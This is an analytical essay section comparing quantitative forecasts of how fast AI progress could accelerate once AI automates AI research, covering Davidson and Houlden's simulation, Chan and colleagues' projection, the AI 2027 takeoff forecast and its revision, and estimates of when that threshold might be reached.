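The three-year figure relies on growing investment and better chips, so it is not an estimate for a software-driven takeoff. It also doesn't require a discontinuity, because Davidson assumed that ability rises smoothly with effective compute. He acknowledged that his model largely leaves out MIRI's concern that someone might find a new approach that works much better than deep learning.

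Davidson's model originally put human-level AI at around 2040. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that compute and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected, and that with newer data his model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. His forecast of progress after human-level AI has become more cautious, at least for software. In the 2023 model's median scenario, AI advanced further in two years than it would in decades at the ordinary pace, mostly through software. Two years later, Davidson and Houlden gave only about a 20 per cent chance that software improvements would fit ten years of progress into one. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the later model holds compute fixed.

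### A year of progress after full automation

Davidson and Houlden simulate what happens after AI takes over all the research, with 30 faster AI systems in place of each person. Nobody pauses the work to check safety or to understand what the AI systems have done. The simulation draws four inputs from these ranges:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up in software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
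| Returns to research effort, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room for improvement, in years of AI progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Doublings of the pace when parallel labour doubles | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

They also assume that software has supplied half of recent AI progress, so they count two years' worth of software progress as one year of overall progress. They conclude that progress over a year could easily be more than 3 times as fast as in recent years and might be more than 10 times as fast, but would not be 30 times as fast without a major new paradigm.

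The immediate speed-up accounts for most of this. Software has to improve at 6 times its old pace to produce three years of overall progress in one year. Davidson and Houlden's range for the immediate speed-up, from 2 to 32, covers four doublings. They treat each doubling as equally likely, so the chance of a speed-up of at least 6 is 60 per cent. The table compares their results with this simpler calculation, which leaves out the feedback loop and the ceiling on software.

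| Overall progress, at recent rates | Simulation | Immediate speed-up alone |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years in one year | 57% | 60% |
| At least 10 years in one year | 18% | 17% |
| At least 3 years in four months | 41% | 21% |
| At least 10 years in four months | 12% | 0% |

Feedback hardly changes the odds over a full year, because it speeds up some runs and slows others, but it matters much more for short bursts. Someone who doubts that r is above 1 could therefore still accept the one-year forecast, as long as they also accept the sudden speed-up that comes with full automation.

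The evidence for that speed-up is thin. One survey asked five AI researchers how much AI of this kind would speed up AI progress. Their answers ranged from 2 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of 5, which implies that software would progress 10 times as fast. When the survey asked the same people about each source of gain separately, such as having fewer bugs or running smaller experiments, the mean almost tripled to 14, or 28 for software. Researchers interviewed for the *AI 2027* scenario estimated that a tenfold cut in their compute would slow them down by 40 per cent. *AI 2027* derives a speed-up of 21 from that estimate. Davidson and Houlden's median of 8 is deliberately cautious.

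Their median for r also depends on judgement. They started from an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision, raised it to 4 to account for better capabilities and further training, then lowered it to 1.2, mainly because hardware would stop growing and returns would worsen over time.

### What limits the size of the burst

The limit on how far software can improve determines how long rapid progress can last. If only six years' worth of progress remains when AI takes over research, faster research cannot produce more than that. Davidson and Houlden consider values up to 16 years' worth, so their model rules out 30 years of progress in one year by assumption.

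They estimate the ceiling by comparing AI with the human brain. A person's learning over a lifetime takes roughly 10^24 calculations. If training the first fully automated researcher takes 10^28 calculations, it is 10,000 times less efficient than human learning. They allow for this factor to be anywhere between 100 and a million.

Davidson and Houlden then ask how much better than the brain a learning system could be. One large potential gain comes from data. The brain has about 10^14 synapses, but if it receives one data point per second, it gets only about 10^9 in thirty years. Under a scaling rule for language models, the best ratio is around 20 data points per parameter, so a network with 10^14 parameters would need two million times as much data as the brain receives. If the rule applied to brains, a model trained at that ratio could match a person with about 30,000 times less training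 compute. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the best ratio for a brain could be completely different.

After adding gains from better data, better algorithms and closer coordination, they put the ceiling four to ten orders of magnitude above human learning. The total distance is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, and they count each order of magnitude as one year of progress because effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. Even the low end is a millionfold gain, far more than the 700-fold improvement that Cunningham and colleagues report for reaching GPT-2's level.

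A new paradigm could exceed this ceiling if it produced much better AI without a matching gain in efficiency. The model omits this possibility and the possibility that current methods stop improving soon after AI takes over research, so it underestimates the chances of both very large and very small outcomes.

MacAskill's best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, three to five years of progress will happen in one year. He gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance to much larger explosions. His estimates add little independent support to Davidson and Houlden's analysis, since he considers it the best he knows of and gave them feedback on it.

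Whether three to five years of progress in a year would count as a fast takeoff depends on how much AI has to improve. OpenAI took three years to get from GPT-2 to ChatGPT, and another three to get from ChatGPT's first model to o3, a reasoning model. Davidson and Houlden expect that a similar gain, starting from AI as good as top human researchers, would produce AI that is significantly superhuman in many fields. Six years of progress would be a millionfold increase in effective compute. Based on an estimate by Greenblatt, they suggest that this could turn 30,000 expert-level AI researchers into 30 million superintelligent ones, each thinking four times as fast.

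### Acceleration without an immediate speed-up

Chan and colleagues project a tenfold speed-up within about a year and a half, starting from today's pace and leaving out the immediate speed-up. This holds only if r stays at Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 and no other limit slows progress. By the end of that period, progress that takes a year at today's pace would take about five weeks.

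Each doubling of software efficiency takes 76 per cent as long as the one before, so nine doublings take 17 months. At today's pace they would take about 40 months, so software improves only about 2.4 times that fast on average over the period.

Most of the acceleration comes at the end. Under the same formula, all later doublings together take less than two more months, however many there are. By then, three-month training runs would already be a severe constraint, so the formula is least reliable for this final period, when it predicts the most dramatic acceleration.

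The figure of a year and a half also averages over quite different cases. If doubling the number of researchers exactly doubles the rate of progress, a tenfold speed-up takes about 15 months when r is 1.9, takes about three years when r is 1.2, and never happens when r is below 1. Davidson also co-wrote this projection, so its agreement with his other work is weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be.

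### The *AI 2027* forecast

*AI 2027* is a scenario in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its own research. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimate how fast this would happen after OpenBrain builds a "superhuman coder" in March 2027. With 5 per cent of its compute, the company could then run 30 times as many coding agents as it has researchers, each 30 times as fast as its best programmer. But people would still choose the experiments, so the forecast starts before the automation threshold.

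Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long today's staff would need to reach each later milestone without help from AI or more training compute. They then divide each estimate by how much AI speeds up the work, raising the speed-up gradually between milestones.

| Milestone | Time for people alone to get there from the previous one | Speed-up from AI, start to end | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as good as the best human AI researcher | 4 years, or a 15% chance of none | 5 to 25 times | July 2027 |
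| AI vastly better than any human AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 times | November 2027 |
| AI vastly better than people at every cognitive task | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 times | April 2028 |

Nineteen years of work takes about nine months at 25 times the human pace and four weeks at 250 times. The median for that stage, four months, is between the two. Altogether, more than a century of human research takes about a year.

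These forecasts are very uncertain. The estimated time people working alone would need for the last stage ranges from 2.4 years to a million years, and the 80 per cent interval for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says the method's biggest weakness is that it's hard to know how to ask about the time people would need. Few people have useful intuitions about how many decades a fixed staff would take to build something far more intelligent than themselves. Davidson and Houlden estimate that their model gives only about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion faster than Kokotajlo and Lifland's median.

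The 15 per cent in the table is the chance that the first superhuman coder can already do the rest of a researcher's job. In that case, one model would take AI straight from automated coding to fully automated research. This part of the forecast is the closest to the idea that the next model could set off a takeoff, but it is a guess about which skills are hard to learn. Kokotajlo and Lifland support it by pointing out that people are bad at predicting which skills those are.

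### Research taste in the revised model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replaced these estimates with a model that tracks research taste. Explaining the change to AXRP, Lifland said that even unlimited coding labour would speed up research only about 15-fold, because experiments would still need compute. He said that AI with twice the taste gets twice as much from each experiment.

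Whether better taste can keep progress accelerating depends on whether taste improves faster than further gains become harder to find, a comparison like the one that determines r. Suppose each tenfold gain in software efficiency makes an AI's taste four times as good, but the next tenfold gain takes five times as much research. Each gain then takes 25 per cent longer than the one before. If taste improved sixfold instead, each gain would take about 17 per cent less time.

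In the *AI 2027* model, each doubling of AI's contribution to research took about 30 per cent less time than the last. In the revised model's median case, each doubling takes 20 per cent longer than the last if only AI's research taste improves. The main reason for the difference is that the revised model uses a lower estimate of how quickly AI gains taste, based on how long AI has taken to move through the range of human ability in other fields. Improvements in taste alone make progress accelerate in 38 per cent of the revised model's simulations, and in 17 per cent progress accelerates at least as sharply as in the old model.

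The revised model still gives a 38 per cent chance of a takeoff as fast as *AI 2027*'s median, because compute keeps growing and better coding helps a little. This estimate therefore does not reflect software alone. With Lifland's own parameters, the model gave a 26 per cent chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence in under a year, and a 43 per cent chance in under three years. He raised these to 30 and 60 per cent, mostly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip research, chip production and the wider economy. Much of his confidence in a takeoff within three years therefore depends on hardware.

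In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added the time needed to train new models to its forecast, which made the predicted takeoff somewhat slower and a very fast one less likely. Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecast that month, also allowed for unforeseen delays, giving a 25 per cent chance that they would prevent a takeoff of less than six months.

However, Lifland raised his estimate of AI's rate of improvement in taste by about a tenth after seeing early results from a research taste evaluation. Rapid recent gains on TasteVal, which measures taste in nearly the same unit, also favour the faster part of the model's range, though TasteVal's tasks have clear scores.

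### When AI might cross the threshold

All the figures for progress after full automation apply only if AI gets that far. For their latest estimate of when AI will fully automate coding, Kokotajlo and Lifland prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. In August, Kokotajlo put the speed-up at 2 times, with the amount above 1 doubling every five months. He guessed that the speed-up would reach 20 times when a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. The amount above 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes just over four doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date around May 2028.

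In surveys of Anthropic's staff, the reported speed-up rose from 1.25 to 4 times in seven months, so the excess over 1 doubled about every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened this doubling time to about 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was above the long-term trend, and it treated part of the gain as a one-off jump rather than a new pace. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, Kokotajlo's calculation would give a date near the end of 2027.

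Extrapolating company revenue and METR's time horizons gives similar dates. Kokotajlo finds this mildly reassuring, but the three methods are not fully independent, because the same people chose the inputs for all three. The forecasters also found that real progress had been about 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in the *AI 2027* story. For all their dates, they assume that governments and companies do nothing to slow AI down.

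Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a bolder forecast in May 2026, putting the chance of an AI fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60 per cent, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. He meant a system that could carry out the instruction "Make a better version of yourself" without help. Clark knows Anthropic's internal evidence, but Axios also notes that such warnings help the company's reputation for responsibility.

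Clark's forecast is about automation and implies little about speed. An AI might train its successor by following a known recipe, take as long as people do, and improve on itself only slightly. Davidson and Houlden start from a more demanding milestone, AI that is fast and cheap enough to replace every researcher thirty times over. If the two milestones were the same, multiplying Clark's 60 per cent by their 57 per cent would give a chance of about 34 per cent that AI reaches the milestone by the end of 2028 and then makes three years of progress in one year. Their milestone is harder to reach, so the combined chance should be lower.

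Surveys of larger groups have mostly covered dates, and the answers depend heavily on the wording. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming humans "in every possible task", but 2116 for all occupations becoming "fully automatable". A machine that could do every task could presumably do every job, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

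### How much the forecasts depend on a jump

All of these forecasts can produce rapid progress without a discontinuity. In Davidson's 2023 model, AI automates jobs gradually. Chan and colleagues start from today's pace of progress, and Kokotajlo extrapolates steady exponential growth in how much AI helps programmers.

Davidson and Houlden's main simulation comes closest to needing a capability jump, because it starts with a sudden speed-up. But they also ran a version in which AI's help builds up over five years. The chance of three years of progress in one year stayed almost the same, at 59 per cent, and the chance of ten years of progress in one year rose to 32 per cent. The increase comes largely from more favourable inputs. Since this version starts earlier, they assume that more improvements remain and that r begins at a median of 1.7.

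None of these simulations and forecasts uses the size of the next model's capability jump as an input. A large jump would change the forecasts mainly by bringing the threshold closer. In Kokotajlo's calculation, a new model that immediately doubled the excess speed-up for programmers would bring automated coding forward by five months. The jump would change the forecast of how fast progress goes afterwards only if it also gave forecasters a reason to revise their estimates of how quickly AI's research taste improves or how much harder new ideas become to find.
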